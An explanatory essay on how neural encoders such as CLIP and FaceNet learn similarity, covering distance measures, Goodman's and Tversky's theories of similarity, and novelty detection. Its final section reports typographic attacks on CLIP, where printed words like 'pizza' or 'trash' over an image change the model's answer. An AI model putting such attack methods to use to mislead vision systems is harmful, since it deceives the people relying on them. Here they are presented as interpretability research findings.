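# Learned similarity metrics: why neural networks judge unlike things alike, and what follows for detecting novelty

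## How a network measures similarity

A learned similarity metric measures how alike two inputs are. A neural network derives the metric from training data, instead of a person defining it by hand. Image search engines use such metrics to find pictures that resemble a query, and face recognition systems use them to decide whether two photographs show the same person. The resulting groupings often match what people expect, but some are puzzling.

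Suppose an image network compares a photograph of a person with three legs to a large stock of stored photographs, some of which show other people with unusual bodies. Suppose also that the closest match it finds is an ordinary picture of one particular politician. A person given the same task would probably have chosen a picture of another unusual body, so what does "close" mean for the network?

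### Embeddings and neighbours

The network in the example is an encoder, which turns each input into a fixed-length list of numbers called the embedding. Google's Gemini Embedding 2 (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) is an encoder for text, images, video and audio. It converts the input into a sequence of small units, or tokens, and computes a vector for each. It then averages these vectors, and a final linear map turns the average into 3,072 numbers. Other encoders produce far fewer numbers. Google's face encoder, FaceNet (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015), computes 128 per face.

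The individual numbers in an embedding mean little. Rotating a whole set of embeddings changes the numbers but none of the distances or angles between the embeddings, so all of the network's information about similarity is in those distances and angles.

The gallery is the set of stored examples, and a new input's nearest neighbour is the gallery example whose embedding is closest to its own. A program finds it by computing the similarity between the new embedding and every stored one and keeping the example with the highest, so every input has a nearest neighbour even if nothing in the gallery resembles it. Researchers often keep the *k* most similar examples instead. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this to compare encoders by the neighbours each one produces.

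The method that produced the politician match works well in ordinary use. Shanbhogue and colleagues tested Gemini Embedding 2 on a search for matching images among 200,000. It scored 79.4 percent on a measure of whether the top result is right, compared with 69.5 percent for an older Google model.

### Distance and angle

Two measures of closeness are common. The Euclidean distance between embeddings u and v is the length of the straight line between them:

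‖u − v‖ = √((u₁ − v₁)² + … + (uₙ − vₙ)²)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which ignores their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + … + uₙvₙ) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Two inputs are close when their cosine is large or their distance is small.

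Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can give different nearest neighbours. If the new input has the embedding (1, 0) and the gallery holds (3, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the nearest neighbour by cosine similarity is (3, 0), because it points in the same direction. The nearest neighbour by Euclidean distance is (0.8, 0.6), which is about 0.63 away, while (3, 0) is 2 away.

Many encoders remove this disagreement by dividing each embedding by its length, so that all embeddings have length one. Expanding the squared distance then gives:

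‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2(u₁v₁ + … + uₙvₙ) = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

As the cosine rises, the distance falls, so both measures rank the gallery in the same order. The formula also explains the scale in FaceNet, where squared distances run from 0 for identical embeddings to 4 for opposite ones. Schroff and colleagues show a few difficult face pairs that a threshold of 1.1, equivalent to a cosine of 0.45, sorts correctly into same person and different people. The two measures agree because of geometry, which does not make either a good measure of likeness. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that for some models the cosine is arbitrary.

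### How an encoder learns

What the distances reflect depends on how the network was trained. Training adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) to reduce a loss, a score of how badly the network does on a chosen task. That task sets the standard of similarity, sometimes without anyone intending it.

The oldest of the common tasks is classification. Engineers train a network to sort inputs into a fixed list of categories, then discard the final layer and use the numbers in an earlier layer as the embedding. Face recognition systems before FaceNet worked this way, with a list of known people as the categories. Schroff and colleagues object that the method is indirect, because one has to hope that the embedding also works for faces outside the list. The network is trained only to tell the categories apart, so any sensible distances between embeddings are a by-product.

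Other losses act directly on the distances between embeddings. One is the contrastive loss, which Masana, Ruiz and colleagues (2018) use in *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection*. It takes two inputs at a time and depends on the distance D between their embeddings. A pair from the same class adds ½D² to the loss, so training pulls the embeddings together. A pair from different classes adds ½ max(0, m − D)², so training pushes the embeddings apart until D reaches the margin m.

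FaceNet uses a triplet loss, which compares distances with one another. Each triplet consists of an anchor a, a positive p (another picture of the same person) and a negative n (a picture of somebody else). With f(x) for the embedding of x, the loss is:

max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + α)

Schroff and colleagues set the margin α to 0.2. Suppose the positive is at squared distance 0.5 from the anchor. A negative at 0.6 gives a loss of 0.1, so training pushes it away. A negative at 0.8 gives a loss of zero, so the triplet has no effect on training. They trained on 100 to 200 million face images of about 8 million people. The identity labels show which images are of the same person, but they don't specify which different people should be near each other.

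Captions supply a broader standard of similarity. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million images with accompanying text, collected from the internet. A batch of N images and their N texts has N² possible pairings, of which N are real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairings and lowers that of the other N² − N. CLIP's batch size of 32,768 gives more than a billion false pairings in each step. Radford and colleagues first tried training the network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned much more slowly that way.

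During training, CLIP relates images through their captions and never compares two images directly. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the objective as giving similar embeddings to images that can be described similarly. How similar the three-legged person is to other images therefore depends on what people on the internet write next to pictures.

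Most successors keep the idea and change the details. In *SigLIP 2* (2025), Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues train a model to classify each image-text pair separately as matching or not. Their data set contains 10 billion images and 12 billion alt-texts, the short descriptions that web pages attach to images. They also train the image encoder to support captioning and, towards the end of training, to produce an embedding from part of an image that matches the embedding of the whole image.

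That last task comes from self-supervised learning, which needs no captions or labels. The encoder receives altered versions of one picture, such as cropped, flipped or recoloured copies, and training makes their embeddings agree. By choosing the alterations, the designers choose some invariances in advance. An invariance is a property of the input that can change without changing the embedding. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a large encoder of this type.

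Caption matching is currently the most common approach, and *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) calls it the dominant paradigm for visual representations that transfer to new tasks. *TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) names Perception Encoder and MetaCLIP as recent caption-matching image encoders and DINOv3 as a self-supervised one. SigLIP 2 and the paper's own encoder, also called TIPSv2, combine the two methods. Gemini Embedding 2 also learns from matched pairs, but its pairs may join text, images, audio or video. Two of these encoders can place the same photograph next to different neighbours even when both are working correctly.

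### Why distance zero does not mean identity

The word "metric" has a strict meaning in mathematics. Suárez-Díaz, García and Herrera (2018), in *A Tutorial on Distance Metric Learning*, give three axioms for a distance d on a set:

- Coincidence: d(x, y) = 0 exactly when x and y are the same.
- Symmetry: d(x, y) = d(y, x).
- Triangle inequality: d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), so a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

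Symmetry, the triangle inequality and d(x, x) = 0 together imply that distances are never negative, because 0 = d(x, x) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, x) = 2d(x, y). By contrast, *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013) remarks that there is no general agreement on what a similarity function is, and that almost any function of two inputs can count as one.

Euclidean distance satisfies all three axioms on embeddings, but the distance it gives between two photographs, d(x, y) = ‖f(x) − f(y)‖, may not. This distance is still symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality, and is zero between a photograph and itself. Coincidence fails, however, if two different photographs have the same embedding, in which case d is a pseudometric rather than a metric. For example, if the inputs are pairs of numbers and the encoder keeps only the first number, the distance between the different inputs (2,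 5) and (2, 9) is zero.

Real encoders must also give some different images the same embedding, because there are more possible images than embeddings. A FaceNet embedding fits in 128 bytes, which allows 2¹⁰²⁴ different embeddings. A colour image of 96 by 96 pixels, the smallest size that Schroff and colleagues used, takes 27,648 bytes at three bytes per pixel, which allows 2²²¹¹⁸⁴ different images. Most of these images are noise that no camera would produce, however, so the count does not show whether an encoder produces collisions, which are pairs of photographs that a person could tell apart at a glance but whose embeddings are nearly the same.

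Training is meant to merge some inputs. Schroff and colleagues observe that a loss on pairs encourages the network to map all images of one person's face to a single point, whatever the pose or lighting. They preferred the triplet loss partly because it lets those images remain spread out. Training can also merge too much. When they trained on only the hardest negatives, the network could collapse and give every face the same embedding.

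Treating all inputs at distance zero from each other as a single item turns a pseudometric into a true metric, as Suárez-Díaz and colleagues explain. An encoder therefore measures distances between groups of inputs, and training determines which inputs share a group.

### What the politician match could mean

Novelty detection means flagging inputs that are unlike the known examples. A detector that uses embeddings flags an input when its embedding is far from those of the known examples, so it misses a novel input whose embedding is close to that of a known example.

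Masana and colleagues trained a network with the contrastive loss on handwritten 2s, 6s and 7s, then gave it other digits, photographs of house numbers and everyday objects, and random noise. The network mostly placed the unrelated images apart from the three familiar groups, but it placed the new digits too close to them. This was a toy problem, and they judged the result from a three-dimensional plot. Still, as in the politician match, the inputs most similar in kind to the familiar ones were the hardest to separate from them.

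Four explanations could account for the match, and several may hold at once. The simplest is that the two photographs share features, meaning properties of the input that the embedding represents. Perhaps both show someone in a dark suit at a lectern with a flag behind. Training on captions gives pictures with similar descriptions similar embeddings, and two pictures of speeches may have similar captions. For the embeddings to be far apart, the difference of one extra leg would have to outweigh everything the scenes have in common.

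It is also possible that the embedding contains no information about the leg. FaceNet works on tight crops of the face, so a third leg would never reach the encoder. An encoder that takes in the whole picture can still lose this information later. Yang and colleagues note that merging the vectors for an image's regions into one can discard fine detail, and a leg may cover only a few regions.

The arithmetic that turns embeddings into scores and ranks also affects which images a program judges similar. A ranking always puts some photograph in the gallery first, even if all of them are distant. The order depends on how much weight each direction in the embedding carries. Yang and colleagues used lists of nearest neighbours to predict how well an image encoder would work with a language model. When they rescaled the embeddings, without retraining any encoder, so that a few directions no longer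 dominated, the average correlation between prediction and outcome rose from 0.194 to 0.782. Their result concerns thousands of neighbour lists, not one odd match, but it shows how much this arithmetic can matter.

Finally, the encoder may not be faulty. Its training may have produced a consistent standard of similarity that differs from ours, with much more weight on the occasion of a photograph than on the number of legs. Calling the match a mistake would then mean judging the encoder by a standard that its training never supplied. People give a third leg so much weight because they know how bodies are normally built.

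## What it means to call two things similar

The encoder's politician match might be a mistake if there is a fact about which photograph most resembles the picture of the three-legged person. Otherwise, the match can only be wrong by a standard that somebody chooses. Philosophers and psychologists argued about this long before image encoders existed, and much of what they said applies to embeddings.

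### Goodman's argument

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the best-known case that no such fact exists. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), he tries one definition of similarity after another and rejects each.

If two things are similar when they share at least one property, then everything is similar to everything, because any two things share some property (a photograph and a teapot both weigh less than a ton). If similar things must share all their properties, then no two different things are similar. We could instead compare pairs, and say that a and b are more alike than c and d if they share more properties. But Goodman argues that any two things share exactly as many properties as any other two, a surprising claim with a short proof, given below.

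One could also add up the importance of the shared properties instead of counting them. Goodman thinks this is better, but objects that importance changes with context and interest. At an airport check-in, a bystander may notice the bags' size and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about where the bags are going. He also imagines three glasses, one of water, one of hydrochloric acid and one of water with red dye. The two colourless liquids look most alike, but a thirsty person should group the water with the dyed water.

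Goodman concludes that a statement of similarity is incomplete until someone says in what respects the things are similar. The word "similar" then becomes unnecessary, because saying that two photographs are similar in showing a man at a lectern just means that both show a man at a lectern. He therefore calls "is similar to" little more than "a blank to be filled". For example, the three-legged person may well be similar to the politician in setting, but not in anatomy.

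The problem applies even to simple qualities such as pitch. Middle C is close in frequency to the D next to it, but in another way it is more like the C an octave higher. Psychologists can map tones or colours from people's judgements, and Goodman accepts that such a map can serve as a standard measure of similarity if different methods produce nearly the same one. He adds that the laboratory results create this measure rather than reflect one that already existed. Training an encoder on captions could also be said to create a measure of similarity rather than reflect an existing one.

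### The ugly duckling theorem

Satosi Watanabe, a theorist of pattern recognition, turned the claim about counting into a theorem. He named it after Hans Christian Andersen's ugly duckling because it seems to imply that the duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

The simplest version, which Goodman uses, counts membership in any set of objects as a property. Given N objects, two of them share a property for each set that contains both. Each of the other N − 2 objects can be in or out of such a set, which gives 2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2ᴺ⁻² shared properties, whichever two objects are chosen.

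Let N = 3, with photographs of the three-legged man (M), a person with three arms (A) and the politician (P). M and A share two properties, {M, A} and {M, A, P}. M and P also share two, {M, P} and {M, A, P}. One could read {M, A} as "has an unusual number of limbs" and {M, P} as "stands at a lectern", but each counts as one shared property.

For N = 4, add a photograph of an ordinary bather (B). The 16 possible sets then divide as follows for M and A:

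| Which of the two belongs | Sets | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Both M and A | {M, A}, {M, A, P}, {M, A, B}, {M, A, P, B} | 4 |
| M only | {M}, {M, P}, {M, B}, {M, P, B} | 4 |
| A only | {A}, {A, P}, {A, B}, {A, P, B} | 4 |
| Neither | { }, {P}, {B}, {P, B} | 4 |

Exchanging A and P throughout the table leaves the numbers the same, so any score based only on these counts is equal for all pairs. One such score is the number of properties two objects share divided by the number that at least one of them has. It is 4/12 here and 2/6 for three objects, and it is also one third for any larger N.

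Weighting some sets more than others breaks the tie. If there are three objects, M, A and P, and {M, A} has a weight of 5 while every other set has a weight of 1, the sets containing both M and A have a total weight of 6, and those containing both M and P have a total weight of 2. Moving the weight of 5 to {M, P} reverses the result.

Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, examines which assumption of the proof to give up. The proof works for finite numbers of properties too, so the problem doesn't arise only because real things have infinitely many. Blumson argues that many theories still fail even though they deny that every arbitrary set corresponds to a real property. For instance, he argues that on the philosopher David Armstrong's theory, each thing has at most one property, so any two different things resemble each other to degree zero. Blumson's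 own solution is to weight properties by how natural or important they are. That makes it possible to rank resemblances, though Goodman would ask who decides which properties are important.

In engineering, someone has to decide which properties count toward similarity. The pattern-recognition site 37steps describes a designer who worries that the chosen features are wrong and considers adding many combinations of them. The classifier would then overtrain, meaning it would fit chance details of the training examples, so the designer keeps roughly the original list and accepts its bias. An encoder acquires its bias in training. It needs some such bias, because an encoder that gave every possible property equal weight could not rank the gallery by similarity.

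### Tversky's contrast model

The psychologist Amos Tversky studied how people weight properties. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, assumes that people faced with a task select a limited list of relevant features from everything they know about an object. If A and B are the feature sets of objects a and b, the similarity of a to b is:

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here A ∩ B contains the features that both objects have, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is. The weights θ, α and β are zero or more. Tversky calls this the contrast model because it contrasts common features with distinctive ones.

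Suppose the three-legged man and the politician share four scene features, each with salience 1, and differ only in the man's unusual body, which has salience w. With all three weights set to 1, their similarity is 4 − w. Now suppose another photograph shows a second person with an unusual body, on a beach, with four different scene features, also with salience 1. The two unusual people share w and differ in eight scene features, so their similarity is w − 8. The second person is a closer match to the three-legged man than the politician is only if w is greater than 6, meaning the unusual body counts for more than six scene features.

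The model predicts people's ratings fairly well. Tversky asked 48 people to rate the similarity of every pair among 12 vehicles, and another 40 to list each vehicle's features. He estimated each feature's salience only from how often people listed it. The resulting measures of common and distinctive features had a multiple correlation of 0.87 with the ratings.

The weights also depend on the question. Tversky asked one group which of two pairs of countries was more similar, and 67 percent chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. He asked another group which pair was more *different*, and 70 percent again chose the two Germanies. He argued that people attend more to common features when judging similarity and more to distinctive features when judging difference. His subjects knew a lot about the Germanies, so they could think of many common and distinctive features.

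### Asymmetry and context

When people judge how similar a is to b, Tversky argues, they focus on a, so a's distinctive features count for more and α is greater than β. Subtracting the formula for S(b, a) from the one for S(a, b) gives:

S(a, b) − S(b, a) = (α − β) [f(B − A) − f(A − B)]

The less salient object is therefore more similar to the more salient one than the reverse. For example, the letters F and E share three strokes, and E has one more. If each stroke is a feature of salience 1, with θ = α = 1 and β = 0.5, the similarity of F to E is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, while that of E to F is 3 − 1 = 2.

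Tversky and Yoav Cohen tested this prediction on 32 people. They flashed two block letters on a screen, one after the other, for about a millisecond each. Each person knew one of the letters, the standard, in advance and had to decide whether the other was identical to it. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1 percent of the time when the standard contained all of the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4 percent of the time when the other letter contained the standard.

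Ratings of countries showed the same pattern. Two groups of 77 people rated the similarity of 21 pairs on a 20-point scale, with the order of the countries reversed between the groups. On average, people gave higher ratings when the less prominent country came first, as in "Poland is similar to the USSR". These effects are modest, and Tversky says that symmetry holds in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others.

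No single distance can reproduce the asymmetry. Euclidean distance and cosine similarity are both symmetric, so a formula that converts either one into a rating can't give 2.5 in one direction and 2 in the other.

Nearest-neighbour searches can still give one-sided results. On a line with points at 0, 2 and 3, the nearest neighbour of 0 is 2, but the nearest neighbour of 2 is 3. Likewise, the politician could be the closest match to the three-legged person without the reverse being true. This asymmetry depends on the other points nearby, whereas Tversky's exists between two objects on their own.

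Similarity judgments also depend on context, which is hard to explain with a fixed distance. Tversky asked people which of three countries was most like Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49 percent chose Sweden and 36 percent chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, Sweden fell to 14 percent and Hungary rose to 60 percent. Under a fixed distance, changing the third country can't change whether Sweden or Hungary is closer to Austria. Tversky argued that including Norway leads people to group Sweden with Norway and Austria with Hungary, which makes the features behind that grouping more salient.

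Vote splitting could account for much of this shift, however. Norway may take votes from Sweden, as Poland takes them from Hungary. The Nordic countries together lost only 9 points, from 49 to 40. *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, a replication project, reproduced Tversky's effect but found no sign of it after ruling out vote splitting. Vote splitting cannot explain another of his findings, that people rated neighbouring countries as more similar when the list mixed European with American pairs than when every pair came from one continent. That difference only just reached statistical significance, so the evidence for context effects is weaker than the evidence for asymmetry.

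A geometric model can allow for both effects if it doesn't measure similarity as distance. Pothos, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2015), in *Progress and current challenges with the quantum similarity model*, represent a person's mental state as a vector and each concept as a subspace, such as a line or a plane. They project the vector onto one concept and then the other, and take the squared length of the result as the similarity. If the concepts are lines, the final length depends on the angle between the lines and on the angle between the state and whichever line comes first, so reversing the order can change the similarity. They represent context with additional projections before these two.

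### Tversky's measure in a neural network

Training a network by small adjustments to its weights requires a formula that changes smoothly, but a feature either belongs to a set or doesn't. Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning (2025), in *Tversky Neural Networks*, solve this by making each feature a vector that the network learns. They multiply the object's vector by the feature's vector, number by number, and add up the results. If the total is positive, the object has the feature, and the total measures how much of it. For a feature that both objects have, they combine the two amounts, for instance by multiplying them. The network also learns θ, α and β.

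Doumbouya and colleagues used the formula in a layer that compares an input with learned prototypes, one for each category. They put this layer at the end of ResNet-50, an image network, and tested it on bird species. With the rest of the pretrained network frozen, accuracy rose from 36.0 to 44.9 percent. When they trained the whole network, it rose only from 83.6 to 83.7 percent. The new layer also had more parameters than the one it replaced, which may explain some of the improvement.

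When the language model GPT-2 was trained from scratch, replacing several of its layers reduced perplexity from 134.06 to 117.59 with 28.5 percent fewer parameters. Lower perplexity means a model predicts text better. In one of the settings that started from pretrained weights, the ordinary model was slightly better, at 19.99 against 20.46.

After training, α was greater than β, as Tversky's theory predicts for people. But the experiments measured performance on classification and text prediction, not agreement with human ratings, so they don't show that the network judges similarity as people do. The formula alone also wouldn't change the politician match. The network would still have to learn a feature for the number of legs and give it enough weight, which is unlikely if the training task never depends on legs.

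### Where people's standards come from

People often agree about which things are similar without first specifying in what respects. In *Natural Kinds*, Quine (1969) accepts that counting shared properties cannot define similarity, because any two things are both members of any number of sets. But he argues that people are born with a rough spacing of qualities, in which some are closer together than others. Otherwise nobody could learn a word like "yellow" from examples, since every new case would be equally close to those examples. Quine suggests that natural selection favoured spacings that led to successful predictions, and that science later revises them.

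If Quine is right, human judgements of similarity are not arbitrary, but they reflect a history that an encoder doesn't share. Most people would match the three-legged person with another unusual body because of how humans weight different features. A caption loss doesn't directly train an encoder to weight them the same way.

In *Respects for Similarity* (1993), the psychologists Medin, Goldstone and Gentner give Goodman a different reply. They argue that the act of comparing two things fixes many of the respects in which they are similar. People line up the parts of the two things, and the way the parts correspond determines which properties they notice. The man's legs stand out when he is compared with a three-legged stool, and his suit and the lectern stand out when he is compared with the politician. An encoder of the kind described earlier computes each embedding separately, so it records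 the same things about the man whether the program then compares him with a stool or a politician.

*Similarity After Goodman* (2011), by the philosophers Decock and Douven, uses Tversky's model and a newer geometric one to argue that Goodman was right about a good deal but wrong to dismiss similarity altogether. *Similarity-based reasoning in conceptual spaces* gives experimental support for giving distance some role. Participants built personal maps of how similar various mammals are, then judged the strength of thirty arguments that extended a property from some mammals to another. For the vast majority of participants, distances on the map reliably predicted these judgements, and a map that combined everyone's answers predicted them even better. But all the comparisons were between mammals and served one kind of inference, and Goodman thought similarity was clear enough in such confined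 settings.

### When a neighbour is wrong

Whether a neighbour is wrong depends on what the match is used for. *Possibility, relevant similarity, and structural knowledge* gives a general form for arguments from similarity: x has property P, x and y are relevantly similar relative to P, so y has P. Prediction by nearest-neighbour search follows this form. The gallery example has a known property, and the user concludes that the new input has it too. The neighbour is wrong for that purpose if the conclusion is false.

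If an archivist wants pictures of political speeches and the three-legged person is giving one, the politician is a good match. The same match is wrong for a doctor looking for unusual anatomy, or for a program that takes the closest match as the person's identity. In a more ordinary case, Goodman points out that a lower-case "a" can look more like a "d" than like a capital "A". A system should put "a" near "d" if it compares shapes, but not if it reads text.

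Once the purpose of a comparison is stated, we can count errors by checking how often the nearest neighbour has the property that matters. The same embeddings may do well at matching images by setting and badly at matching them by anatomy. Sometimes training already sets the purpose. If a face encoder is trained to place pictures of the same person close together, it makes an error when it places a stranger's picture closer. A caption encoder that ignores a third leg may have learned its task well, and the mistake may be the choice to use it for finding unusual bodies.

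The purpose of a comparison is harder to state in novelty detection. A doctor can name the property that matters, but someone trying to catch any unfamiliar input doesn't know in advance how the next one will be new.

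## Shared features that bring unlike images together

Shared features could explain the politician match if the extra leg carries too little weight to offset the similarities in the rest of the scene. An invented example shows how much weight the leg would need.

### A calculation with four features

Suppose an encoder records four yes/no features of each photograph, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

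| Photograph | Suit | Lectern | Edited-photo look | Extra leg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-legged man (the new input) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Politician | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Another three-legged person | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The suit, the lectern and the edited look each have weight 1, and the extra leg has weight w. The squared distance between two photographs is the total weight of the features on which they differ. The three-legged man differs from the politician only in the leg, so their squared distance is w. He differs from the other three-legged person in the other three features, so their squared distance is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The politician is nearer whenever w is below 3.

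If w = 9, the squared distances are 9 to the politician and 3 to the other three-legged person, who is then the nearest neighbour. If w = 0.01, they are 0.01 and 3, and the politician is much nearer. The embedding still records the third leg, and a program could look it up, but the leg hardly affects the distance.

Cosine similarity has the same threshold. Coding an extra leg as √w instead of 1 builds the weight into the embedding. The man's cosine similarity is then √(3/(3 + w)) with the politician and √(w/(3 + w)) with the other three-legged person. For w = 9 these are 0.50 and 0.87, and for w = 0.01 they are 0.998 and 0.06.

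The threshold is 3 because the two three-legged people differ in three other features. If they differed in thirty features of weight 1, the third leg would need a weight above 30 to bring them together.

This explains why the match could be a politician, but not why it is this one, since every suited speaker with the same edited look would be at the same distance. A fifth feature, of weight v, could represent association with this politician. Its value is 1 for his photograph, 0 for other speakers and a for the three-legged man. It adds v(1 − a)² to the man's squared distance from the politician and va² to his squared distance from any other speaker. The politician is therefore closer than the other speakers only if a is greater than one half, and a smaller value makes this match less likely. The match could also occur without such a feature if the gallery holds thousands of pictures of this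 politician, because one of them is likely to have nearly the same setting as the new photograph.

### What captions reward

Training strengthens features that reduce the loss. In an encoder that learns from captions, these features help pick out the right caption from the others in the batch. If a batch contains pictures of several speeches, the speaker's identity can separate them. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) points out that pictures of politicians and celebrities speaking are among the most popular on the internet and are hard to caption without knowing who is talking.

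Training data contains far more examples of some politicians than of others. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) gives caption counts for 420 politicians in LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images. Forty of the politicians had more than 10,000 captions each, and 15 had none.

Captions much less often specify how many of something a picture shows. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, found counting words in 8.8 percent of LAION-2B captions. They checked 100 of these by hand and estimated that only 1.7 percent of the whole collection describes a visible count. The word "black" alone occurs in 3.2 percent. They explain the shortage with a principle from the study of conversation, that people say as much as the listener needs and no more. "Six cats" is rarely more useful than "a group of cats", and counting takes effort.

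People don't usually write that a person has two legs, but they do mention what is surprising. Kamath and colleagues note, for example, that people are more likely to write "green banana" than "yellow banana". Someone who posts a picture of a three-legged person may therefore mention the third leg. But such pictures must be very rare, so the loss hardly ever depends on counting legs.

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, prove what happens in an idealised case where captions never mention a property. In their model, an image x depends on properties such as shape, size and colour, and its caption t depends on only some of them. The image encoder f and the text encoder g minimise:

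E‖f(x) − g(t)‖ − ½[H(f(x)) + H(g(t))]

The first term is the average distance between an image's embedding and its caption's embedding. H is entropy, which is larger when embeddings are more spread out, so the second term prevents the encoders from giving everything the same embedding. A caption's embedding can't vary with a property that the caption leaves out. If the image's embedding varied with that property, the two embeddings would not always match, and the first term would grow. At the lowest possible loss, the image embedding therefore depends only on the properties that captions describe correctly.

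The theorem assumes unlimited data, continuous properties, an embedding with exactly as many numbers as properties to keep, and a simplified version of CLIP's loss. Still, Cai and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained small networks with a more practical loss on simulated data with ten properties. When the properties were independent, they could predict the mentioned ones almost perfectly from the embedding and the omitted ones hardly at all. Some omitted properties became partly predictable when the properties were correlated, because the mentioned ones carried information about them.

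Correlation may explain how an encoder learns to recognise the look of an edited photo. Cai and colleagues searched the captions of LAION-400M, a smaller collection, for 146 visual concepts. On average, a colour appeared in 2.16 percent of captions and a type of photo post-processing in only 0.0118 percent. Yet OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a summary of the work by Goh and colleagues, lists a part of CLIP that responds to signs of digital alteration. Edited pictures may tend to have particular subjects, such as jokes about public figures, that captions do mention. Captions may also often mention editing when a picture has been edited. As Cai and colleagues acknowledge, their percentages cover all captions, so they don't measure how often writers name a property that is actually in the picture.

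### Units for public figures

The part of CLIP that responds to altered images is a unit, or neuron, one of the numbers the network computes on the way to the embedding. Goh and colleagues studied units in a layer near the end of the image encoder in four CLIP models, looking at which pictures and written words activated each unit most strongly. In a sample of 50 units, they judged that 76 percent had a clear meaning, 18 percent mixed several meanings, and 6 percent were unclear.

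Some units responded to a particular public figure in photographs, drawings and images of the person's name. Donald Trump was the only person for whom such a unit was found in every model. To study the Trump unit, researchers collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees, and a person sorted these into categories without seeing the activations. Among images that activated the unit by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90 percent were related to Trump. The unit also responded, more weakly, to Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, who had worked closely with him.

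The unit detected more than speeches. To compare people in a similar setting, the researchers searched for photographs of various public figures "giving a speech at a microphone". The activation still varied with the person and was highest for Trump. In the invented example, a suit and a lectern alone would probably not activate the unit strongly. Other details might, since the unit also responded to campaign hats and caricatures.

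Goh and colleagues measured what activates the unit, but that doesn't show that the unit causes any particular match. The embedding combines thousands of units, and most of the people CLIP recognises have no unit of their own. Similarly, CLIP could often tell that a photograph came from San Francisco, but OpenAI's researchers found no San Francisco unit. They suspected that the information was in a direction, a particular combination of many units.

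More recent work searches for such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first network's internal vectors into simpler parts. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes the method. It approximates an internal vector x as:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)n₁ + f₂(x)n₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each n is a direction of length one, and each f(x) measures how strongly the image has that feature. Only a few of the f(x) are above zero for any one image. These strengths take the place of the yes/no entries in the invented example. If b is zero and the directions are at right angles, multiplying the vectors of two images x and y number by number and adding up the results gives:

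f₁(x)f₁(y) + f₂(x)f₂(y) + …

A feature adds to this sum only if both images have it. If only one does, the feature lengthens that image's vector, which lowers the cosine. This is an approximation, because feature directions in real networks overlap, but it shows how shared features raise the similarity between two images.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that features found this way respond more consistently to a single concept than the original units do, in both CLIP and SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2. The improvement can be small. In one set of comparisons, the original units scored 0.48 on a measure of this consistency, and the new features scored between 0.50 and 0.54. The score is also calculated using another image encoder to compare the images that activate a feature, so it depends on that encoder's standard of similarity.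 According to *Beyond Semantics* (2026), features in CLIP differ in scope as well as meaning, where scope is how much a feature depends on the wider context in the image. Features for an extra leg and for a political rally could differ in this way.

Even a very selective unit may have little effect on the output. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) tests this in language models, which also have units tied to particular people and things. For 131 of 200 entities in Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing the entity's unit disrupted recall of facts about that entity alone. Candidate units could often be found in other model families, but suppressing them had much less consistent effects. These experiments concern factual recall rather than image similarity, but the same doubt applies to the Trump unit. Showing that a person unit caused the politician match would require changing its activation and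 checking whether the nearest neighbour changes.

### Written words that override the object

Writing in a picture can also act as a shared feature. One CLIP unit responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and Goh and colleagues used such links to fool the model in what they called a typographic attack. CLIP's top answer for a photograph of a chihuahua was the correct breed, with a probability of 17.5 percent. After they printed the word "pizza" over the picture eight times, the top answer was pizza, at 83.7 percent.

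They repeated the attack on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. Adding "trash" changed the answer to "waste container" 95.4 percent of the time, though the added text altered only 7.6 percent of the pixels. "Meow" produced "Siamese cat" in 46.5 percent of cases, and "$$$" produced "piggy bank" in 36.4 percent. The classifier had to choose one answer from a fixed list, so the embedding may still have contained information about the original object, even though the writing had more influence on the choice.

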